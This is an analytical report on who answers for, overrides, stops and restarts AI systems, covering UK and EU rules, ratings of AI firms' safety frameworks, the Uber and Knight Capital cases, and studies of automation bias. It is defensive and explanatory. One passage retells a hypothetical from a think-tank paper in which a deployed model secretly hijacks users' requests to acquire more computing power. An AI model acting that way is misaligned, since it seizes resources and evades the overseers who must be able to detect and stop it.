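The "reasonable steps" standard still applies when a supplier does the work. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which immediately ran into serious trouble. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 under a conduct rule with the same test. The officer had not made sure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly or obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The same reasoning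 would apply to a bank that buys an AI agent.

The regime has no separate post for AI. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, said that any use of AI falls under the senior manager for the business area concerned. It also pointed to the chief operations officer, who is responsible for technology, and the chief risk officer. At a large lender, three managers could therefore each be considered responsible for the same agent, unless their statements specify which of them is accountable. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on who is accountable for harm from AI and how much assurance senior managers should obtain.

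The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter promise to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, owning them, monitoring their management and checking that the arrangements work. Executives own the risks, and a board committee can oversee them. The executive in charge of monitoring should not also run research or product development. Signatories must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for these jobs. These commitments deal with budget and independence better than most schemes. But the owner of cyber risk at a company may have no say over a particular test run, so the company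 still needs an owner for the run.

From September 2024, the Australian government gave most federal agencies 90 days to name accountable officials for AI. An agency can give the role to one person, the chair of a committee or several officials. They answer for how the agency carries out the government's AI policy, and they report new high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency. Because the role covers the policy rather than individual systems, an agency could comply without anyone answering for a particular chatbot. A revised policy, in force since 15 December 2025, adds an accountable owner for each use of AI that it covers and a register of those uses.

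During an incident, the owner of a particular AI use is the easiest person to identify, but a senior manager has more power and more to lose. An organisation needs both, along with a record of which manager each owner reports to.

### What AI companies promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI examined how far AI developers had gone towards this in public. In December 2025 they scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, which explain how developers will manage catastrophic risks. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria and two others reviewed all the scores.

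The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI. The results most relevant to named accountability were these:

| Criterion | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Clear owners for risks | Microsoft, 75% | Anthropic and NVIDIA 50%; nine companies 25% or less |
| Escalation procedures | NVIDIA, 75% | Anthropic, G42 and xAI 50%; five companies 10% or less |
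| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%; eight companies 0% |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | Meta 25%; Amazon 10%; nine companies 0% |
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model | Six companies, 75% | xAI and Cohere 10%; the other four at least 50% |

Companies scored highest on planned decisions, such as whether to release a model, and much lower on who owns a risk from day to day. OpenAI's framework, for example, scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group but no more than 25% for risk ownership. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer makes decisions about risk or checks the decisions of others.

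These scores rate companies' written frameworks, so a company can score badly despite good internal rules if its framework is vague, or score well while breaking detailed promises. The researchers checked whether a process existed, but not how well it would work. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a low score is less damning than it looks, and comparing companies is more useful. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each governance criterion would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so most companies could improve by copying their competitors.

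Some of the frameworks have changed. In August 2025, during the assessment, xAI replaced several firm commitments with "may", which lowered its score for escalation. For example, a promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that the company might do so. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy but have not scored the version that replaced it in February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic no longer commits to pausing on its own if its safeguards fall short, a change for which it published extensive reasons. OpenAI has since announced the escalation rules that followed the Hugging Face breach. The 2025 scores are therefore a baseline and no longer a reliable ranking.

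The wording of these documents now also has legal weight. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write them vaguely.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming one person can make it easier to blame the wrong one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human nearest to a failure in a highly automated system can absorb the blame, despite having had little control, and so protect the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

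One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. In aviation, US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even when software does most of the flying. Elish observes that pilots are still held responsible even though they now share control with designers and computers.

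The same question arose for AI after a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across the road. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her correctly, according to Bus and Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The operator was looking down, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device.

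Uber had made several decisions that increased its reliance on the operator. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan or separate safety division. Elish adds that the Volvo's own emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks, its supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their growing complacency. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and in 2019 prosecutors decided that they had no basis for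 charging the company. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The operator had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, so she only partly fits the description of someone blamed without having had control. Elish wrote before the full findings came out, but Elish's doubts about the job itself still hold. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works and then taking over in seconds. Uber chose to rely on one person to do this, and only the operator faced criminal punishment.

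This is a serious objection to naming an accountable person for every AI system, since the easiest person to name is the one nearest the screen. The usual reply is that accountability must match control. If Uber had named the executive who decided how many operators each car should have, and who could have kept the cars off the road until a safety plan existed, investigators would have had someone to question about those decisions. Holding the executive accountable would not have excused the operator, who would still have had to answer for the video.

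Matching accountability to control is hard because nobody fully controls an AI agent. An owner needs control over whether the system runs, under what conditions, and who monitors it, but does not need to predict its every action. Similarly, the UK's "reasonable steps" test holds managers only to what someone in their post could have done. It protects a manager who took sensible precautions, but does little for one who has formal powers and cannot use them in practice.

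At the lender, the analyst who discovers the fault on Monday morning should have to explain why the warning went to only one person. The executive who let the agent run unwatched should be held accountable for what happened over the weekend.

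## Who may override, stop and restart an AI system

The executive who answers for the lender's agent may well be asleep when it fails, so other people need the power to act. There are four such powers, and an organisation can give each to a different person.

| Power | What the holder may do | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Reject an output | Refuse or change one result while the system keeps running | An underwriter turns a refusal into an approval |
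| Restrict the system | Limit what it does, for whom, or how fast | The agent sends approvals itself but passes every refusal to a person |
| Stop the system | Halt it completely | The agent handles no applications |
| Restart the system | Put it back into use after a stop | The agent goes back to work on Wednesday |

The first three make up override authority. Organisations that say a human can always override their AI often mean only the first, which is little help against a fault that repeats. An underwriter who finds ten wrongful refusals in a row can correct them, but the agent will produce ten more in the next hour.

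### Between doing nothing and switching off

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists what a developer can do about a dangerous model that people are already using. It focuses on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. The list is for developers who still control access to the model, so it doesn't cover models that anyone can download. Most of the steps have an equivalent for an ordinary deployer.

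| Step | Examples for a developer | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some users, or keep only an approved list | The agent handles applications from existing customers only |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | The agent handles five applications an hour, and staff check each one |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs, or prevent the model from carrying out tasks | The agent drafts letters but cannot send them |
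| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut off outside tools | The agent sorts payslips but makes no lending decisions |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | The agent stops |

A developer can combine these steps and take them in any order. At the lender, holding back the refusals would have ended most of the harm, and 18 people an hour would still have had their loans approved. But a restriction only works if it covers the fault, so the case for a complete stop is stronger when staff know less about the cause. On Monday morning the analyst knew that refusals had risen but not why, so the approvals might have been wrong too.

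*Deployment corrections* illustrates this with an invented case. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a model's answers become unrelated to the questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small list of essential users, who continue to receive the faulty answers. By five o'clock the security team knows that the requests have been hacked, but not by whom. The head of security and the chief executive are asleep. The team's leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The team later discovers that the model itself was hijacking users' requests to get more computing power.

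The team leader could do this because the plan allowed it. O'Brien and colleagues want every plan to define who may decide, but leave open how to divide that authority. They ask developers to consider how much to automate, how many people should share the power, and how binding the plan should be.

### Formal and real authority

The right to make a decision does not guarantee control over it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but will usually approve it if the subordinate knows much more and they want roughly the same thing. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

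In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose a project. With probability *E*, the superior learns enough to choose independently and picks the best project from the superior's point of view, which is worth *B*. Otherwise the superior approves whatever the subordinate proposes. The subordinate has a proposal with probability *e*, and on average it is worth a fraction *α* of *B* to the superior. The closer their interests, the closer *α* is to 1. If learning about the projects costs the superior *g(E)*, the superior can expect

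*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g(E)*.

In human review, the AI system takes the role of the subordinate. It always has a proposal, so *e* is 1, and *E* becomes the share of cases that the reviewer examines properly. Suppose a reviewer is responsible for 200 flagged outputs a day but has time for only 20, so *E* = 0.1. Suppose also that the system is right in 80% of flagged cases and the reviewer is right in every case they examine. The result is 20 + (180 × 0.8) = 164 correct decisions a day, compared with 160 without a reviewer.

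This reviewer has formal authority over 200 decisions but corrects only four of the day's 40 errors and approves the other 36. Four is a generous estimate, because people tend to over-rely on what a machine proposes. A second reviewer would correct four more. Choosing the cases better could correct many more, since 20 well-chosen cases might contain half of the errors.

Aghion and Tirole also find that, in their model, an organisation does best when its superiors have slightly too much to supervise, because subordinates whose proposals usually go through have more reason to work on them. Software does not work harder when people supervise it less, so an organisation that overloads the reviewers of an AI system loses control without gaining this benefit.

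Aghion and Tirole's result on urgency matters most in an incident. When a decision loses value while the superior investigates, the superior investigates less and is more likely to rubber-stamp it. They were thinking of short-lived products, but an executive whom an engineer calls at three in the morning is in a similar position and will probably do whatever the engineer recommends. Requiring the executive's permission then delays the response by the length of the call, or of several unanswered calls, and adds very little scrutiny. This result is theoretical, and Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure.

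### Many people or a few

An organisation that decides who may stop a system has to weigh the risk of halting a working system (a false stop) against the risk of leaving a faulty one running (a missed stop).

At the lender, stopping the agent for an hour delays 40 applicants, while the fault would wrongly refuse ten applicants an hour. If a wrongful refusal is as bad as 20 delays, stopping a faulty agent for an hour prevents harm equal to 200 delays. On these figures, the analyst should stop the agent whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%. An analyst who sees refusals nearly double can therefore be right to stop the agent while far from certain that there is a fault.

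When a missed stop is so much worse than a false one, it makes sense to give many people the power to stop the system. Suppose each person on duty has a 30% chance of stopping a real fault, and a 1% chance of stopping a healthy system in any given month. One person misses 70% of faults. Ten people who act independently miss fewer than 3%, while the chance of a false stop in a month rises from 1% to nearly 10%. The lender should accept more false stops in exchange for missing fewer faults.

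Colleagues do not act independently, because they look at the same screen and each may expect somebody else to act. So it helps to separate permission from duty. Ten people can have permission to stop the agent, but on each shift one of them must stop it if a trigger is met.

Any worker on a Toyota production line can trigger a pause with the Andon cord, a well-known form of shared authority. O'Brien and colleagues note that Amazon has copied the idea by letting customer support agents withdraw a product after complaints of defects. These pauses are fairly cheap and easy to undo. Switching off a model that emergency services depend on might lead to deaths, and nobody would give every support agent that power. Fewer people should therefore have the authority to order more damaging stops, provided that somebody on every shift still has it.

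Managers may object that junior staff do not understand the commercial consequences. The "contingent delegation" that Aghion and Tirole describe answers most of this objection. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can reverse the decision afterwards, with some loss. If the analyst stops the agent at nine, the head of lending can argue for a restart at ten. Senior judgement still counts, but the agent does not keep refusing people while the managers discuss it.

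Their model suggests that subordinates who can stop an agent themselves may also have less reason to withhold information. Subordinates whose interests differ from their superior's may withhold it because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule them. For example, an analyst who expects the head of lending to protect sales has a reason to say little about a doubtful refusal rate. That reason is weaker if the analyst can stop the agent even if the head of lending disagrees.

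### Why restarting needs more approval

Stopping a system is usually urgent and easy to reverse, but restarting it can nearly always wait for evidence, and a mistaken restart brings the harm back. Senior approval is also more useful for a restart, because executives who have a day to study the evidence can form their own view instead of repeating an engineer's.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly each paused a clinical trial after a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment was responsible. O'Brien and colleagues explain that either the company or an independent safety board can order such a pause. The board then investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review its recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this can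 be cumbersome.

They want an "extremely high bar" for putting a model back into use once it has shown that it can cause a catastrophe, with tests that ideally involve outsiders. They also warn that a provider whose contracts promise customers a minimum uptime will feel pressure to restart early, so those contracts should make an exception for dangerous faults.

If the bar for restarting is so high that every stop leads to a week of committee meetings, staff will hesitate to stop anything. It is better to have two restart procedures. When an investigation shows what set off the alarm and that it was harmless, the duty manager can restart the system at once and record the reason. When the fault was real, or nobody can explain the alarm, the accountable executive has to approve the restart on the evidence. Failing to find a fault should not count as showing that there was none. OpenAI repaired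 the routes it had found in July 2026, and its agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart.

### When two people must agree, and when nobody should have to

Requiring two people to agree makes an action rarer and slower. That suits actions that can wait and would do harm if wrong, such as restarting a system after a real fault, lifting a safety limit, or deleting a model that investigators may still need. It does not suit emergency stops, because either person may be unreachable. If two managers each answer the telephone 90% of the time, independently of each other, both will answer only 81% of the time.

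The second person also has to examine the case separately. Aghion and Tirole show that when several superiors share the benefit of a decision, each may have less reason to investigate, because each can rely on the others. Two people can therefore both sign without either having examined the case.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic restrictions where people would respond too slowly and developers can define the threshold clearly in advance. They point to nuclear reactors, whose protection systems trigger a shutdown when sensors detect abnormal readings. They want people to be able to act as well, since thresholds set in advance will miss failures that nobody foresaw. They suggest low thresholds for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and high thresholds for a shutdown, because automatic restrictions can also trigger too often.

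The lender could have held back all refusal letters whenever the agent refused more than 45% of applicants over two hours. The agent normally refuses 30%, and chance would rarely push the rate above 45%, but the fault raised it to 55%. The lender would probably have started holding letters at about eight on Friday evening, after some 20 wrongful refusals instead of 750.

### When only the provider can switch the system off

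The lender can control what the agent has access to, even though it cannot shorten the provider's four-hour response time during an incident. If the letters go out through the lender's own mail system, staff can hold them. If the agent has to log in to the lender's loan records, the IT department can cancel its login. Either step would have prevented the last 40 wrongful refusals. The lender has to set up these controls when it installs the agent, because it cannot intercept letters sent directly from the provider's computers.

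The contract should cover the rest by giving the customer a contact who answers at any hour and a stop on request, without requiring proof of a fault. There is a precedent in financial markets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's outstanding orders at the member's request when the member cannot do so for technical reasons.

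A provider can also withdraw a model when its customers are not ready. O'Brien and colleagues advise providers and customers in safety-critical fields to agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own machines avoids both problems, but it must do all the monitoring and stopping itself.

### What European law requires

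Three EU laws deal with these powers. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has the widest scope. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of Article 14 of the Act. Under that article, a provider must supply a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", leave it unused in a given case, "disregard, override or reverse the output", intervene in its operation, or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

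The Act requires the provider to build a stop button, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither provision specifies how many people should be able to press the button, or who may restart the system.

The Act requires verification by two people in one situation, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. The deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks guard against each person relying on the other. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

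These rules are not yet binding. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the whole block of rules that contains both articles. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the new date is in August 2028. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

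The rules for algorithmic trading are older and more specific. They have applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately, in an emergency, "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at every trading venue it is connected to. This "kill functionality" does not undo completed trades or prevent an algorithm from sending new orders, so the firm also needs a way to shut the algorithm down without disrupting the market.

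Other articles of the same regulation assign the powers more precisely than the AI Act does:

- **Stopping.** Compliance staff must have the kill function themselves or be able to contact someone who has it at all times. The firm needs a policy on its use, and must review and test these arrangements every year.
- **Restarting.** After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until "a designated staff member" re-enables it.
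- **Overriding a safety limit.** If the firm wants to send an order that its own controls have blocked, the risk management function has to verify the order and a designated individual has to authorise it. The firm may do this only temporarily, for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances.

A machine or one person can therefore stop trading, but only a designated person can restart it, and exceeding a safety limit requires two separate approvals. Such detail is easier in a regulation that covers a single industry with well-understood failures, but an AI deployer could still copy the pattern.

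Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, which use software to allocate and supervise work, to employ enough people to oversee the effects of automated decisions. These people must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override the decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. It also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

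Article 26(2) of the AI Act does not protect staff who stop a system in good faith. The lender's analyst would have authority under the Act, but also a good reason not to use it if a false stop could damage their career. The lender can fill this gap by promising in writing not to penalize anyone for a stop made in good faith. Staff will judge the promise by how the lender treats the first person who stops the system unnecessarily.

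### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One morning in 2012, its software traded out of control for about 45 minutes. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the people around it faced the same decisions as the operators of an AI agent. The most detailed public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case and neither admitted nor denied the findings (SEC, 2013).

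In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and no written procedure required a colleague to check. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once activated it. Because a 2005 change had disabled the part of the function that detected when an order was complete, the server would keep buying or selling indefinitely if the function was activated.

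The first warnings came an hour and a half before trading began. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

After the market opened at 9:30, the router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block any orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to run the old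 function too. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute of faulty trading.

Knight's staff could not realistically have rejected individual outputs at about 1,500 trades a second. They also could not restrict the system, because they did not know which orders were causing the trouble, so the only option left was to stop it completely. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that its technology personnel needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

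The order does not establish that anyone lacked permission to disconnect. Senior people were watching from the opening, so someone with formal authority was probably available. They seem to have lacked both the information to use that authority with confidence and a rule that would have made the information unnecessary. The position was far above its limit, which was reason enough to stop before anyone knew the cause.

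The failed repair supports strict control over restarts. The technology team removed the new code from seven servers, which in effect put an old, untested program into service on them during an emergency. If Knight had required a stop before any repair and a second person's approval before the servers traded again, it would probably have lost some time and little money to the mistake.

Even a well-placed person with clear instructions might have needed five minutes to stop the trading, and at the average rate Knight would have lost about $50 million in that time. Only an automatic stop could have kept the loss small. Knight knew how to build one, because it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data on a live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that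 system but did not consider broadly whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Stopping the router would also have harmed customers. It alone accounted for about 1% of trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it when the market opened would have left them waiting. Staff who did not yet know how fast the losses were growing may have thought a quick repair was the cautious choice.

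## Whether people use the power to override

Someone with the authority to disconnect Knight Capital's router was probably watching from the moment the market opened, yet the router traded for 45 minutes. Many laws and company policies assume that an AI system is safer when a person is allowed to override it. Researchers and journalists have examined that assumption in medicine, child protection, policing, insurance and programming, but mostly by studying whether people reject a single wrong output. There is much less evidence on whether people would stop a whole system.

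### What effective oversight requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

| Condition | What the person needs | How an underwriter at the lender could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | The refusal letter has already gone out |
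| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it | The screen shows the agent's decision but not the payslip |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | After hours of similar cases, the underwriter's attention has drifted |
| Fitting intentions | The aim of reducing risk, with due regard for other interests | The underwriter mainly wants to clear the queue |

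A right to override gives people causal power at most. It may not give them even that, because some options only appear to be available, such as a stop button that does not work.

According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for an outcome when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An underwriter who cannot see the payslip is unlikely to catch the error, and so should not be blamed for it. This seems to match how participants felt in *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, than those who had one.

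Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the system. Their conditions can help an organisation find weaknesses in its oversight, but it still has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. It can cause errors of commission, as when an underwriter signs a refusal because the agent read a salary as zero, even though the payslip shows a normal one. It can also cause errors of omission, as when a manager ignores angry calls because the monitoring screen shows no alarm.

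Careful people are also prone to relying too much on automated systems. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational to focus on other things, and for a long time nothing bad happens. Psychologists call the result "learned carelessness". People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and ignore a system's good advice after seeing it fail. Telling staff to be more sceptical may therefore replace one kind of error with another.

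*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers invented the product and chose its error rate, so these figures show how strongly a trusted suggestion can mislead people, but not how often such mistakes happen in hospitals.

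### Evidence from before 2025

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide any of these protections.

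An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by employing someone to approve everything. American judges do often override risk scores, but frequently to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Under policies that call for meaningful involvement, reviewers are usually supposed to understand the algorithm, but explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

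The main counterexample comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. From August 2016, call workers saw a risk score between 1 and 20 when they decided whether to investigate a family. The tool flagged the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the flag. A technical fault fed wrong data into some of the scores. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with the corrected ones.

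Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those that the tool should not have flagged. They did better when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. After these investigations, the agency accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had noticed real problems.

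These results show that people can correct a faulty system in real, high-stakes work. But most of the scoring errors were small, and workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged cases. The study also examined past decisions, so it could not isolate what helped the workers.

Spanish police use VioGén, a statistical tool that estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can raise the score, but a 2014 study found that they left it unchanged in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) treats this as evidence that officers delegate their judgement to the system. The figure alone cannot establish that, because a reviewer who made no mistakes would also accept 95% of the scores from a system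 that was right 95% of the time.

The key question is how officers respond when the score is wrong. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid whom VioGén rated as low risk in 2022. Police accepted the score, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The same article credits VioGén with reducing repeat attacks overall, so neither her case nor the 95% figure shows that police would do better without it.

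At Cigna, an American health insurer, the time doctors spent on each case is better evidence of how closely they reviewed it than the approval rate. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that software flagged mismatches between diagnoses and procedures, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

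Cigna told the reporters that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) also said that the software simply matches codes, is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and is used after treatment for relatively low-cost procedures. Those features limit the likely harm, but they do not explain how a doctor could judge medical necessity in 1.2 seconds.

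### Experiments with current AI systems

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians with 20 hours of AI training assessed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Its advice was free of errors for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it and that the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower. Patel, in a health newsletter, reports that this group scored 14 percentage points below the other group's 84.9%. The physicians' training and freedom to ignore the advice did not prevent the lower scores. However, the trial compared flawed advice with error-free advice, so it does not show whether the physicians would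 have done better without AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then answer again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. When a physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time.

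Two pathology studies report much lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, although good advice corrected only 29 wrong judgements. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of lung diagnosis in which pathologists did worse with AI in 0.6% of observations, and in 0.2% they adopted a wrong AI answer with harmful results.

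The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The pathology figures are shares of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, whereas the 64.6% covers only the 48 cases where the physician was right and the AI wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of those cases, which is 35% of them but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. A low overall rate can therefore mean either that reviewers are resisting errors or that the system makes few.

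*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that physicians in ordinary practice had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. This is encouraging, but the comparison did not test whether the physicians caught the chatbot's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises recent randomised trials in which physicians using GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. If the physicians had overridden only the model's mistakes, they would have done better than it did, so they must have rejected some good advice, accepted some bad advice, or both.

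People who oversee agents often have no answer of their own to compare with the agent's. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the supplied checks, which the instructions warned covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

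The participants made some further check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35, and in five of those they did not realise what it meant. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, with 12 people in each. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but barely changed their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than before. They often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process was "reasonable".

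As in the older work, people in these experiments missed errors while feeling sure of themselves. The dermatology study's results are more favourable than those in Green's review, since physicians improved overall and did not follow the AI blindly. The agent studies are less encouraging, but they are small, and nothing serious depended on the result. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they would have checked more if the task had been high-stakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the research on oversight relies on artificial tasks of this sort.

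Checking only the finished work may also be too late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while they operate, because some of their actions are costly or irreversible.

### What separates success from failure

Allegheny's call workers heard the call and could open the county's records themselves, so they had access to correct data even when the score used wrong data. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts probably helped.

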